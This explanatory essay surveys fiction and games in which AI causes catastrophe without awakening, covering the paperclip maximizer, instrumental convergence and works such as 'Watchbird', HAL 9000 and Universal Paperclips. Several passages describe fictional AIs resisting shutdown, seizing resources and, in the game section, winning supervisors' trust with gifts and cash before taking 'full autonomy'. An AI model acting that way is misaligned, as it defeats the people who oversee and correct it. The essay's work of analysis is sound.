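# Fiction and games that depict AI catastrophe without machine awakening

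## What does it mean for an AI catastrophe to need no awakening?

Science fiction has a long tradition of machines that destroy or enslave the people who built them. In most of the popular versions, the machine becomes conscious, comes to dislike its makers or its position, and rebels. A smaller body of short stories, games and imagined futures has no such awakening. In these works, an artificial intelligence (AI) system does enormous harm because it is good at pursuing a goal, and the outcome would be the same whether or not it felt anything.

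Two plots show the contrast between AI catastrophe with and without awakening. In *The Terminator* (1984) and its first sequel, the American military puts a computer network, Skynet, in control of its strategic weapons. Skynet learns quickly and becomes self-aware. When its operators panic and try to shut it down, it launches nuclear missiles at Russia so that the counter-strike will destroy them. In the other plot, a company tells an AI system running a factory to make as many paperclips as it can. Without ever becoming self-aware, the system improves the machines, buys up steel, invents better ways of making paperclips, stops anyone from switching it off, and eventually turns the whole Earth, including its people, into paperclips.

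In an awakening story, such as Skynet's, the machine becomes dangerous because it becomes conscious, self-aware or resentful. The factory is part of a goal-pursuit story, where the machine does harm by competently pursuing a goal, whether or not it has any inner experience.

### The basic terms

Sentience is the capacity to have experiences, such as pain or pleasure. In everyday speech, people often use "conscious" to mean both this and other things. *Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, a page in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), separates these meanings using the example of a pet dog. Someone who wonders whether the dog is conscious may be wondering whether it really understands things, whether it knows it exists, or whether there is something it is like to be the dog. Only the last of these is sentience.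 The film's description of Skynet as "self-aware" could mean that the network is sentient or merely that it has a good model of itself.

Yudkowsky and Soares, who work on AI risk, expect any extremely capable system to model itself very well, since it would have to debug itself and foresee the effects of its own actions. Their "best guess" is that it could do this without subjective experience, just as a robot arm works without the blood a human arm needs. They add that their argument that such a system would be dangerous does not depend on this guess.

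Agency means choosing actions because they serve a goal, and it need not involve experience. A chess program that sacrifices its queen to force checkmate has a little agency, but few people think it feels anything when it wins.

Misalignment is a mismatch between the goals an AI system pursues and those its makers or users intended. The systems theorist Francis Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, illustrates it with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and forgot that this would include his food and his family. In a small-scale version that engineers call reward hacking, a system in training finds a loophole that earns a high score without doing the job.

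A superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) included scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among those tasks. The computer Deep Blue does not qualify, because it was good only at chess. Corporations and the scientific community can do things no individual can, but they do not qualify either, because they are not integrated enough to count as a single intellect.

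The factory plot requires a very capable system with a misaligned goal and a good deal of agency. It does not require sentience, because the same events would follow in the same order if the machine felt nothing.

### The paperclip thought experiment

The factory comes from a retelling of the thought experiment. Bostrom's 2003 paper describes the experiment in two short passages, and neither contains a factory boss giving an order.

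One passage is part of a list of ways superintelligence would differ from other technologies. Bostrom observes that people are rarely willing slaves, but a superintelligence might serve humanity with "no desire whatsoever to revolt". It might equally have a single arbitrary goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and resist with all its might any attempt to change that goal. In the other passage, a well-meaning team of programmers makes a serious mistake in designing the goal system, and the resulting superintelligence "starts transforming first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into paperclip plants. Surprisingly, given the paper's later reputation, Bostrom concluded that the overall risk would be lowest if people built superintelligence as soon as possible, though with great care, partly because it could protect them from other dangers such as advanced nanotechnology.

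Later versions of the story added the order to make paperclips. The computer scientist Venkat Arun, in *Let's make paperclips!*, asks the reader to imagine giving an AI the single objective of making paperclips, and in Heylighen's version people also program the goal in deliberately. Told this way, the story has the same moral as the Midas myth, that people should be careful what they ask for.

Yudkowsky gives a different account of both the origin and the point. LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer*, a wiki entry on the discussion forum he founded, credits him with the first mention, on a mailing list for futurists. The revision history of LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer* shows that editors moved the credit from Bostrom to conversations between the two men in about 2003. The disagreement about the point has more consequences. According to *Squiggle Maximizer*, Yudkowsky has since said that the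 makers in his version never asked for paperclips. They tried to give the system some other goal, but its internal workings settled on one that looks completely arbitrary to humans, such as filling the universe with tiny molecular squiggles that happen to be shaped like paperclips. Specialists call a badly chosen goal an outer alignment failure, and a system's failure to take on a well-chosen goal an inner alignment failure.

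Yudkowsky made this statement well after the event, and the 2003 phrasing, which describes a mistake in designing the goal system, fits either reading. But a wiser instruction would have saved everyone in the factory version, while no instruction would have helped in Yudkowsky's, because the makers have lost control of which goal the system has. The factory is much easier to picture, which may be why most people know that version. The browser game *Universal Paperclips* also begins with paperclip-making as an assigned task.

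### From a goal to a catastrophe

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, used two claims to argue in general terms that such a dull goal could lead to the end of the world.

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. (On a graph with orthogonal axes, a position on one axis does not fix the position on the other.) Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. His examples of possible final goals include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and calculating the decimals of pi forever. *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, argues for the claim with a thought experiment. If aliens offered a million dollars for every paperclip, people would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many. If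 a mind can solve that problem for money, then some possible mind could solve it without the money, simply because its actions aim at making paperclips.

According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same instrumental goals, such as getting resources or staying switched on, because these are useful for many different final goals. The catastrophe then follows in four steps.

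1. The system has a goal. Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, defines it exactly: the number of paperclips, multiplied by the seconds that each one lasts. If the paperclips last t₁, t₂, … tₙ seconds, the score is U = t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ, and the system always takes the action with the highest expected U, that is, the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Human beings do not appear in the sum, with either a plus or a minus sign.

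2. The goal creates a need for resources. More matter and energy mean more paperclips, and better technology means more paperclips from the same matter. A modest goal does not necessarily help. Bostrom considers a system that must make exactly 32 paperclips. Having made them, it could use further resources to check that there really are 32, and then to check again. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if nothing else scores higher the checking goes on.

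3. The system resists shutdown. A machine that is off makes no paperclips, so staying on raises the expected score, even for a machine that places no value on its own survival. The same reasoning protects the goal itself, because a future version of the machine with some other goal would make fewer paperclips.

4. People come to harm as a side effect. They occupy land, use energy and may reach for the off switch. In Yudkowsky's words, "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you"; it has a use for your atoms.

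The third step doesn't require a machine to fear death, though it is easy to imagine one that does. Bostrom objects to the word "drive", which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had used for these tendencies, because it suggests an inner urge. People have no drive to fill in a tax return, but they do it because the trouble that follows if they don't would get in the way of nearly everything else they want.

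The argument has limits, some of which Bostrom states himself. Expansion might use more resources than it gains if a system lacks efficient technology or is surrounded by rivals as strong as itself. While the system is weak, cooperating with people may be its best way to get paperclips, but the cooperation would last only as long as that remained true. A storyteller can therefore have a helpful machine turn lethal because its circumstances change, even though its goal stays the same.

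### Would an intelligent system keep so foolish a goal?

Many people who hear the story object that a machine clever enough to dismantle a planet would be clever enough to notice that paperclips are pointless. *Squiggle Maximizer* concedes that the behaviour may look more like "super-stupidity" than superintelligence. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2021 that the case for catastrophe uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. They say that in the claim that a superintelligence would escape human control, the word means general intelligence, which in people includes asking whether a goal is worth having, while in the claim that any intelligence can serve any goal, it means only skill at finding means. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) replied that the case for catastrophe still holds when the two senses are distinguished.

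The usual reply is that the machine can reflect as much as it likes, but it needs a standard to reflect by. To reject paperclips as foolish, it would have to act on some measure other than the number of paperclips, and by hypothesis it acts on no other. *Orthogonality*, also from Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, gives the example of a person who must sell tiny titanium cubes to feed a family. Discovering that cubes are boring does not make that person give up, and it would not stop a machine whose actions follow directly from its calculation of what yields the most cubes. The machine might understand morality better than people do without that knowledge guiding what it does.

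A paperclip maximizer would not rewrite its own goal either. Arbital gives the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he judges the pill by the values he has now. A paperclip maximizer would likewise judge a pill for kindness by its effect on paperclips. A machine that can build a shell of collectors around a star to capture its energy can do so even if we define "intelligence" to exclude anything with a silly goal.

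This reply succeeds, I think most readers will agree, in showing that such a machine is possible.

The orthogonality thesis does not show that anyone is likely to build such a machine. Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis concerns what is logically possible and leaves open how hard it would be to give a system any particular goal. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that advocates treat what is possible as if it were likely. Another post there, *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, adds that developers train their systems and cannot write values directly into them, so we can't simply assume that a machine will have one fixed, overriding desire. Yudkowsky, in his version of the paperclip story, starts from much the same fact but concludes that if developers cannot write the goal in, they cannot count on it being good.

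Heylighen's case against the paperclip machine draws on current AI. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from human writing, and he thinks they absorb human values along with human knowledge. He says a model asked to design a system that maximizes paperclip production will never propose human flesh as a raw material. He also argues that a pure maximizer would have too much to calculate, since it would have to plan for every possible obstacle, from rust and termites to meteorites.

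The point about calculation seems weak. Human engineers build factories without a plan for every meteorite, and a machine would only need to plan better than the people in its way. The point about language models is stronger because it concerns systems that exist. But a model that reliably writes decent sentences has shown that it knows what people value, and the titanium cubes example was meant to separate knowing what people value from caring about it. Heylighen also grants that forcing a model to maximize one measure would invite the Midas problem. Experiments would have to show which goals training produces. A fictional plot is coherent if the machine is possible, and the machine's likelihood matters when someone offers the plot as a forecast.

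### Three questions to put to any work

Three questions help to place a story:

1. Does the danger begin when the machine gains consciousness?
2. Does it act from resentment or a wish for freedom?
3. Would the plot still work if it felt nothing?

For the paperclip factory, the answers are no, no and yes. Skynet is harder to classify. The film is an awakening story because the danger begins when Skynet becomes self-aware. But Skynet attacks when its operators try to shut it down, and a network with no feelings would have the same reason to attack if a shutdown would keep it from achieving its goal. With small changes to the script, the plot could work without the awakening.

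Many works give mixed answers of this sort. A machine may have a voice, a temper and a sense of humour to entertain the audience, while its instructions drive the plot. Feelings may also develop only after the catastrophe. Arun imagines that a civilization of paperclip-making machines, long after the last human, might need play and art to keep its engineers inventive, and might develop something like friendship, tribalism and hatred. Those machines would perhaps have inner lives, but their inner lives would have played no part in killing people.

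## Which popular stories work this way, and why do most give the machine a mind?

The goal-pursuit story is much older than the computer. In Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" (1797), a boy alone in his master's house puts a spell on a broom so that it will fetch water for a bath. The broom does this well, but the boy has forgotten the word that stops it. When he splits it with an axe, both halves keep fetching water, and the house floods until the sorcerer comes home. The broom causes the flood without malice, because the boy's order had no stopping point.

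In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) used the poem as a warning about real machines. He argued that a machine may work faster than its operators can follow, so they may not know until too late that they should turn it off. A boy who had to search his master's library for the counter-spell might drown before he found it. Wiener also gave an industrial example, 43 years before Bostrom's paperclips. The owner of a bottle factory set to maximum productivity goes bankrupt from making unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier.

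Wiener put the poem among many tales in which magic is "literal-minded". Another was W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw" (1902), in which a man uses a talisman to wish for £200 without ruling out ways of getting it that he would never accept. Soon afterwards, a factory official tells him that the machinery has killed his son, who worked there, and that the company is sending £200 as consolation.

Jacobs's story fits the type less neatly than Wiener claimed. The soldier who brings the paw from India explains that a holy man put the spell on it to show that people who interfere with fate do so to their sorrow, so somebody did mean harm. The genie in the *Arabian Nights*, also on Wiener's list, has sworn to kill the fisherman who frees him, so the danger he poses has little to do with literal-mindedness.

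### A rule that outgrows its purpose

In Robert Sheckley's *Watchbird* (1953), the literal-minded servant can learn. Scientists in the story have found that most murderers give off an unusual brain wave and unusual glandular chemicals just before they strike. Seven companies build flying machines called watchbirds, which detect these signs and knock the would-be killer down with an electric shock. Because some killers don't produce these signs, detecting them would prevent only about 70 per cent of murders. To stop the rest, the makers add circuits that let each watchbird work out new ways to recognize murder and immediately share them with all the others.

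Gelsen, one of the manufacturers, is uneasy about the learning circuits. His chief engineer, Macintyre, teases him for fearing that the machines will "wake up" and decide to rule the world, and assures him that a watchbird has no more consciousness or volition than a thermometer. Macintyre is right, and it makes no difference. He then lists the five conditions built into the circuits:

1. The watchbird's purpose is to stop living organisms from committing murder.
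2. Murder is an act of violence by which one living organism breaks, mangles, maltreats or otherwise stops the functions of another.
3. Chemical and electrical changes give most murderers away.
4. Some living organisms commit murder without showing these changes.
5. The watchbird can detect those organisms by using data that bear on the definition of murder.

Macintyre thinks the list is foolproof, but its last two conditions free the machines from relying on brain waves, which could be measured in human killers. From then on, the machines rely entirely on a very broad definition.

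At first, violent crime halves, then halves again. Then a watchbird knocks out a slaughterhouse worker, and another gets into a prison and stops an execution. The machines go on to stop a farmer whipping his horse and a hunter aiming at a deer. They also stop an old man swatting a fly, whose weak heart fails from the shock, and a surgeon making the first cut, whose patient dies on the table. Each of these acts meets the written definition of murder. "Everybody took it for granted that we wanted all murder stopped," Macintyre says. Gelsen sees a worse problem. They would have to know what murder is to write the exceptions properly, and if people knew that, they wouldn't need watchbirds.

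The manufacturers try to switch the watchbirds off when they come in for their weekly check. By then the watchbirds have observed what happens when one is turned off and have classed themselves as living organisms. They still have an order to return to the factory, but the order to preserve life is stronger. A watchbird protects itself for the same reason it protects a fly, because it classes both as potential victims. This differs from the paperclip argument, in which the maximizer stays on only as a means to its goal.

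The watchbirds soon count cars and radios as alive, because they are made of metal and run. The Earth counts too, so nobody may plough it. Starvation does not count as murder, because the watchbirds look only for things people do, not things they fail to do. Each time the definition widens, the watchbirds record more murders. They infer that mild shocks have failed and begin giving lethal ones. One victim is a butterfly, which Sheckley describes as "caught in the act of outraging a rose."

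Gelsen proposes to let the watchbirds wear out, which might take a year. Famine has already begun, so the government orders a quicker solution, armoured machines called Hawks that hunt watchbirds. The Hawks learn faster, and in the hurry nobody fits them with restricting circuits. In the last lines, a Hawk discovers that there are other kinds of living organism to kill.

The makers' mistake is an outer alignment failure, a badly chosen goal. They weren't careless in the ordinary sense. A crude machine that stopped most murders was available, and the disaster comes from wanting to stop all of them. Sheckley says the watchbirds have no consciousness, hope or fear of failure. Yet even he, who made mindlessness the point of his story, gives one an emotion in a chase scene, where it fires back "angrily" at a Hawk.

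### Servants, factories and autopilots

Jack Williamson had told a gentler version in "With Folded Hands" (1947). Black robots arrive in a small American town with a directive to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They guard people so strictly that they ban driving, sport, sharp tools and any work that might end in disappointment. They perform brain surgery on people who are still unhappy. Their inventor wanted to make war impossible but gave them no reason to value freedom. The robots remain polite throughout, and the story ends with the hero sitting idle, insisting that he is happy.

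The factories in Philip K. Dick's "Autofac" (1955) also cause harm while doing a helpful job. People built them to supply goods during a war, and they keep supplying the survivors after it ends, using up the raw materials the survivors need to rebuild. The makers left no practical way to regain control of production. A few characters win a brief victory by setting two factories fighting over a scarce metal, but then find that the network has begun firing out tiny seeds, each of which can grow into another factory.

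Wiener had warned about the military use of learning machines. No one could train such a machine on real nuclear wars, he wrote, because fighting enough of them would probably wipe out humanity. It would have to learn from war games, and if the rules for winning did not match what the country wanted, the machine might sacrifice the nation's survival for "a nominal victory on points". This is very nearly the plot of the film *WarGames* (1983). A teenager breaks into a military computer and starts what he thinks is a game called Global Thermonuclear War. The computer's goal is to win, and nothing in its design separates the game from the world, so it tries to find the codes for the real missiles. It plays itself at noughts and crosses, then at every available nuclear war, and stops when it learns that nobody wins.

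AUTO, the autopilot of the giant spaceship in Pixar's *WALL-E* (2008), follows an order that is some seven centuries old. The company that owned the ship had decided that Earth could not be cleaned up and told its autopilots never to return. When a living plant provides evidence that the planet has recovered, AUTO tries to get rid of the plant and confines the captain to his quarters. Nobody had specified when the order should lapse, so generations of people have lived aboard the ship, carried around in floating chairs.

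Two video games present much darker versions of the idea. In *SOMA* (2015), a system called the WAU runs an undersea research station. After a comet kills everyone on the surface, the WAU tries to keep humanity alive without an adequate understanding of what it means to be human or alive. It keeps ruined bodies breathing and loads scans of dead people's brains into machines, some of which believe they are still those people. In *Horizon Zero Dawn* (2017), a company sells military robots that can build copies of themselves and burn plants and animals for fuel. One swarm stops responding to commands. The robots keep fighting, feeding and multiplying as designed, and because the company built in no back door, nobody can stop them before they consume the biosphere.

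For all these machines, as for the paperclip factory, the answers to the three questions are no, no and yes. (*Horizon Zero Dawn* also has a self-aware villain, but it appears long after the swarm has done its damage.) Nearly always, someone could have prevented the disaster with a better definition, an expiry date or an off switch, which matters for what an audience might learn from these stories. In this they resemble the factory version of the paperclip story. Yudkowsky's version, in which the makers try to give the system a decent goal and it ends up with another, hardly appears.

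### Machines that are harder to place

In Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the ship's computer, HAL 9000, learns that two astronauts mean to disconnect it. It kills one of them along with three crew members in hibernation, and tells the survivor that the mission is too important for him to jeopardize. A system with no feelings and the same mission would have the same reason to act, although HAL is known as the great example of a machine with a will of its own. The film leaves open whether HAL has feelings, and much of its force comes from that uncertainty. HAL says it is afraid as the survivor takes its memory apart, but earlier an astronaut tells a television interviewer that nobody can truthfully say whether its feelings are real. The sequel, *2010* (1984), gives an engineering explanation for HAL's behavior: its designers built it to handle information accurately, and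 officials then ordered it to hide the purpose of the voyage from the crew.

*M3GAN*, a horror comedy released in American cinemas in January 2023, begins as a story without machine awakening and later becomes one with it. A toy designer tells a robot doll to protect her orphaned niece from physical and emotional harm, and leaves the doll to judge what counts as harm. The doll comes to treat a neighbour's dog, a bully and the neighbour herself as threats. Up to this point the plot resembles that of "Watchbird". Towards the end, though, the doll announces that it now answers to itself, and the rest of the plot depends on its vanity and resentment.

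In *Tron: Ares* (2025) and *WALL-E*, consciousness makes a machine safe, which reverses the usual story of a machine that awakens and becomes dangerous. Ares, a military program that its owner can bring into the physical world for less than half an hour at a time, develops sympathy for the woman it has orders to hunt and changes sides. The danger then comes from Athena, a program that stays obedient and takes literally an instruction to get the job done by any means necessary. *WALL-E* similarly sets a robot who has developed a personality over centuries of loneliness against an autopilot that has not. These films are no closer to the paperclip argument than the usual story is, because in that argument a machine's feelings make no difference to whether it is dangerous.

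The most prominent recent case is the Entity, the AI villain of *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning* (2023) and *The Final Reckoning* (2025). Its origins would suit a story about a machine that pursues a goal without awakening. Looper's *Mission: Impossible 7 – Who Is 'The Entity'?* explains that American intelligence made it as a tool and that its presence on a Russian submarine was a kind of trial run. But in the first film's briefing scene an official calls it self-aware, and critics accepted that description. SlashFilm's *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning's Big Bad Is a Different (and Timely) Kind of Adversary* describes a program that becomes sentient and, having no ideology, only wants to be left alone.

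The dialogue makes this an awakening story by calling the Entity "self-aware", but the plot would work without that line. Every government in the film hopes to capture the Entity and use it, so a program with almost any goal would have reason to hide from them, mislead them and protect its source code. The scriptwriters presumably kept the line because audiences have heard it before and know what follows from it.

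### Intelligence with nobody home

Awakening stories assume, usually without saying so, that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would have to be conscious. Peter Watts based his novel *Blindsight* (2006) on the opposite premise, that something can be dangerously intelligent without being conscious. The title comes from a medical condition in which people with damage to the visual part of the brain say they see nothing, yet can point to objects or avoid them at better than chance rates. Their brains process what their eyes take in without any experience of seeing.

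In Watts's novel, a human crew meets aliens that have no experiences. The aliens out-think the crew and converse in fluent English without understanding a word in the way a person would. They are hostile because of how humans talk. Human speech is full of people referring to themselves, which takes effort for a creature without a self to decode and gives it nothing useful. The most economical explanation for such signals is that someone is trying to waste the aliens' resources, so they treat ordinary human conversation as an attack.

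The aliens in *Blindsight* have great ability but no inner experience, a combination that Yudkowsky and Soares think likely in a very capable AI. The novel makes this frightening mostly through a human narrator who worries about how much he himself feels. It is only loosely related to the paperclip story, because the aliens are not machines and nobody gave them a goal, and a novel can't show that such minds are possible.

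### How common is the awakening plot?

Mindless machines are less common in popular stories than a list like this may suggest. The clear cases above are mostly magazine stories and video games, plus a 1980s thriller and a cartoon, while the recent blockbusters are mixed cases. Because the list is hand-picked, it cannot be used to estimate a percentage, and the scholarship does not supply one.

Isabella Hermann (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in fiction*, reports that AI films fall roughly into two storylines. In one, a machine with a body tries to become or seem more human. In the other, a computer system wants to rule over people. She lists exceptions, such as the helpful robots in *Interstellar*, and does not count how many films follow either storyline, but she does cite a representative survey that the German Informatics Society carried out in 2019. Germans' top answers for the best-known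 and most influential AIs in science fiction were the Terminator, R2-D2, the talking car KITT, Data from *Star Trek*, Agent Smith from *The Matrix* and Sonny from *I, Robot*. Hermann points out that all of them have human traits, superhuman powers or consciousness. The survey is good evidence that people remember machines with personalities, but weaker evidence about catastrophe, since four of the six are on the human side.

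The category of machines that yearn to rule also hides the difference between a machine that awakens and one that pursues the goal it was given. Hermann's examples include Skynet, from *The Terminator*, and VIKI, the central computer in *I, Robot* (2004). VIKI concludes that people, with their wars and pollution, cannot be trusted with their own survival, and that protecting humanity requires taking control of it and sacrificing some of its members. VIKI looks like a tyrant, but it seizes power because it has worked out that its instructions require it to. The film also makes the familiar suggestion that VIKI has "evolved". A count of films in which a computer takes over would group *I, Robot* with *The Terminator*.

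Larger samples exist, but researchers compiled them for other purposes. In *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022) worked with critics and writers to classify 115 fictional AI systems by nine characteristics. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the study describes four resulting types. One looks very human and usually serves as a metaphor for people. Another, the infrastructure type, looks nothing like a person, is connected to many things and does jobs such as running facilities. The WAU would fit this type. The faceless machine is therefore an established figure, but the 115 systems were chosen partly for diversity, so their proportions are weak evidence about science fiction as a whole. In *What can science fiction tell us about the future of artificial intelligence policy?*, Hudson, Finn and Wylie (2023) led an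 analysis of almost 100 recent works to look beyond the already familiar killer robot.

"Most" is therefore a fair description of the famous films and a guess about everything else.

### Why writers wake the machine

Hermann argues that storytellers wanted drama and chose kinds of AI that suited it, rather than being inspired by AI to tell dramatic stories. Films are made for human audiences, and a machine that resembles a person can be an enemy, a victim or a hero as the plot requires. She quotes the director Willi Kubica, who calls a learning, adapting AI "the perfect thing to have for a story" because a character ought to learn something. A paperclip maximizer also learns a great deal, but what it learns doesn't change it in any way an audience would care about.

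Resentment also has the advantage of needing no explanation, because most readers have wanted to be free of someone. A writer can establish in one line that a machine hates its makers, whereas the previous section needed four steps and a formula to get from paperclips to the end of the world. The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He thinks megalomania comes from the evolution of a particular primate, and that intelligence doesn't require it. This seems right as a criticism of Skynet, but it doesn't apply to the bottle factory or the watchbirds, which have no ambition.

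A villain also has to appear on screen, and software is invisible. The director Christopher McQuarrie settled on a swirling pattern of white light with a recurring sound for the Entity, after deciding against a digital human face. According to Dark Horizons' *McQuarrie Talks Changing M:I-7's Entity*, he changed the colour of an earlier version so that viewers would not think of the Eye of Sauron. In Creative Screenwriting's *Erik Jendresen Talks Mission Impossible 7*, his co-writer Erik Jendresen described borrowing from horror, above all the fear of the unknown. The films still give the Entity a human agent, Gabriel, to make the threats and do the fighting.

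The hero also has to be able to beat the machine, and a superintelligence leaves a hero very little to do in the last half-hour. So the Entity's original source code is in a wrecked submarine, behind a lock whose key comes in two halves. In *Impossible Reality*, the film historian Tom Gunning describes how *The Final Reckoning* turns the struggle over a device that can destroy the program into a physical one, with Tom Cruise climbing across the wing of a biplane, the strain visible in his face.

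Because of these requirements, audiences rarely see some kinds of catastrophe. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom asked readers to suppose that films, television and novels shape their sense of which futures are realistic. Scenarios that make good stories would then seem more probable than they are because they are familiar, a distortion he called "good-story bias". He asked when readers had last seen a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct, with no warning and nobody to replace it. That might be much more probable than heroes driving off an army of robots, but it "wouldn't be much fun to watch". He recommended shifting some belief from the exciting possibilities to the boring ones.

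Bostrom stated this as a conditional and gave no measurements, so it remains a plausible suggestion about psychology. It also applies to his own example of the paperclip factory. That story is a very good one, short, funny and horrible, and it has spread further than drier accounts of the same argument. A reader who corrects for good-story bias should be somewhat less confident in the paperclip scenario, though not necessarily in the duller claim that capable systems with the wrong goals are dangerous.

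The novelist Charles Yu went further in remarks on *Universal Paperclips* that 50 Years of Text Games' *2017* quotes. He said that when machines take over, it will not matter what people think or feel about it. He added that *Homo sapiens* will not be the protagonist, and "there's no reason to think it will resemble a story at all". If he is right, every film about a takeover, even a careful one, is wrong in the same way, because a film needs characters.

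Thriller writer Alan Glynn describes the same problem in Lit Hub's *The Apocalypse We Can't Even See*. In the familiar version, he observes, the machines rise, people fight back, and something essential in humanity survives. Often the machines envy us, which is flattering. The AI that Bostrom describes would notice people about as much as people notice an ant colony under the pavement, and it would have no malice or moral awareness. Glynn asks how anyone would tell that story but doesn't offer an answer.

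### Telling the story anyway

*The Terminator* suggests that writing a villain without resentment is easier than it looks, as long as the villain has a physical shape and a weakness. Skynet wakes up, but it is hardly in the film. Instead, a machine with an assignment chases the heroine, and the soldier protecting her explains that it cannot be reasoned with and feels neither pity nor fear. Audiences found this terrifying. Unlike a paperclip factory, the Terminator has a body of roughly human size that a hydraulic press can crush.

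Writers who also avoid giving the machine a human shape tend to give the feelings to human characters instead. In "Watchbird" they belong to Gelsen, who doubts the project, goes along with it, and spends the rest of the story knowing that he helped. The conflict is among people in a meeting room, and the machines only carry out their decisions. Allegra Hyde gives the feelings to a whole population in her short story about an "Algorithm" that sends people things they haven't ordered but turn out to need. The customers narrate as "we", and the Algorithm never speaks. Lit Hub's *Tool or Terror?* describes how the story's joke gradually stops being funny.

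In *What If Instead of Making Paperclips We Asked an AI Super-Intelligence*, Deni Ellis Béchard describes a novel he began after reading Bostrom's example. Every person on Earth wakes up alone in a room. An AI explains that it has separated them forever for their own protection, and it makes each of them a private world based on their desires. This extends Williamson's idea to the whole planet and lets the writer make any of these people a protagonist.

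Telling the story through documents solves the problem of hopelessness. The player's character in *Horizon Zero Dawn* lives a thousand years after the swarm and pieces together what it did from recordings and messages its victims left. Since the extinction has already happened, nobody expects the people in the recordings to win, and the suspense comes from finding out how they lost. The player also has a separate adventure that can end well. Using a swarm helps too, because a hero can destroy one robot, or ten, which is satisfying but doesn't change the outcome. Sheckley's manufacturers, for example, shoot down 72 watchbirds on one day and 50 on the next.

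The simplest solution is a machine that only follows orders. AUTO needs no inner life because the interesting questions are who gave the order and why no one cancelled it. Such a machine also suits readers who take science fiction as a comment on society. Hermann cites an interpretation of HAL as an organization that blames human error because it cannot admit its own flaws, and "Autofac" works at least as well when read as a satire of an economy that cannot stop producing. Hermann would prefer audiences to read most AI fiction this way, because she thinks literal readings distract them from what companies and governments do to people with the technology. Her complaint is mainly about humanoid robots and conscious machines, so it applies less to AUTO, which does harm by carrying out a company's instructions.

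The drawback of these solutions is that a machine that only follows orders is usually rather stupid, and its mistake has to be obvious enough for a viewer to spot. The watchbirds, for example, cannot tell a surgeon from a knife attacker. A superintelligence would know the difference and might hide its intentions until nobody could stop it, which is much harder to show while keeping the audience informed. The short film *Writing Doom* (2024) is about this problem, and follows a room of television writers trying to devise an AI villain. A game designer can also abandon the human point of view and give the player the machine's goal.

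## How does Universal Paperclips put the player in the machine's place?

In *Universal Paperclips*, the player is the paperclip maximizer throughout, and no human character appears. Frank Lantz, a game designer who ran New York University's Game Center, released the game free on the web on 9 October 2017. It opens with a counter at zero and a button marked "Make Paperclip", and each click adds one to the count. After about six hours, a player can finish with a 56-digit count and a universe that contains nothing but paperclips.

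Lantz told Wired that he began the project to teach himself the programming language JavaScript. He expected it to take a weekend, but it took nine months. His wife, the software designer Hilary Lantz, worked out the equations for exponential growth.

*Universal Paperclips* belongs to a genre that was already close to the thought experiment. *The Ontology of Incremental Games* (Schmalzer, 2019) borrows the designer Alexander King's definition of these "incremental" or "clicker" games, in which a number goes up with little or no effort and the player can spend it to make it go up faster. In *Cookie Clicker* (2013), the best-known example, the number counts cookies. A machine that turns paperclips into factories for making more paperclips also fits the definition.

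### Selling paperclips and earning trust

At first the player seems to be running a small business. Wire costs money, paperclips bring in money, and demand falls if the price is too high. After a hundred clicks the player can buy an AutoClipper, which makes paperclips by itself. The first hint of who is running the business appears after 2,000 paperclips, when the screen displays "Trust-Constrained Self-Modification enabled". From then on the player can add processors and memory to the machine.

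Trust here means the human supervisors' trust in the machine, and it limits how many processors and how much memory the machine may have. Processors generate operations, which the machine spends on research. When the memory is full, idle processors produce a second resource called creativity. 50 Years of Text Games prints the code that sets the rate, which is log₁₀(n) × n^1.1 + n − 1 for n processors. Ten processors give a rate of about 22 and a hundred give about 416, so ten times as many processors produce creativity almost twenty times as fast. This gives the machine a strong reason to want more trust, whatever it is trying to make.

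The supervisors award some trust for reaching production targets, but the targets get further and further apart, and the machine can earn trust faster by giving gifts. A cure for male pattern baldness takes 20,000 operations and earns 20 points of trust. World peace takes 30,000 operations, plus 15,000 units of a currency that the machine earns in game-theory tournaments, and earns only 12 points. The machine can also cure cancer and stop global warming. For the last few points, it gives the supervisors cash. According to TV Tropes' *Universal Paperclips*, an entry in a fan-written catalogue of plot devices, the first cash gift is $500,000 and each one after that is double the last. Ten of them cost about $512 million, which the machine can afford because it has been trading on the stock market.

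Nothing in the game suggests that the presents are fake. The player is at the stage Bostrom described, in which a weak machine gets the most paperclips by being helpful. A player can go through this stage without any thought of treachery, choosing the baldness cure simply because it gives the most benefit for the resources it uses.

Eventually the player can get HypnoDrones, described on screen as "Autonomous Aerial Brand Ambassadors". When the player releases them, the words "RELEASE THE HYPNODRONES" flash in huge letters. In the message log, the player reads that all of Earth's resources are now available for making paperclips, along with the words "Full autonomy obtained".

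### Where the people go

The next screen replaces the price, public demand, bank balance and supervisors with a figure for available matter. It starts at about six octillion grams (6 followed by 27 zeros), the actual mass of the Earth. The figure falls to zero as the player builds drones to harvest the matter, more drones to turn it into wire, factories to turn the wire into paperclips, and solar farms to power everything.

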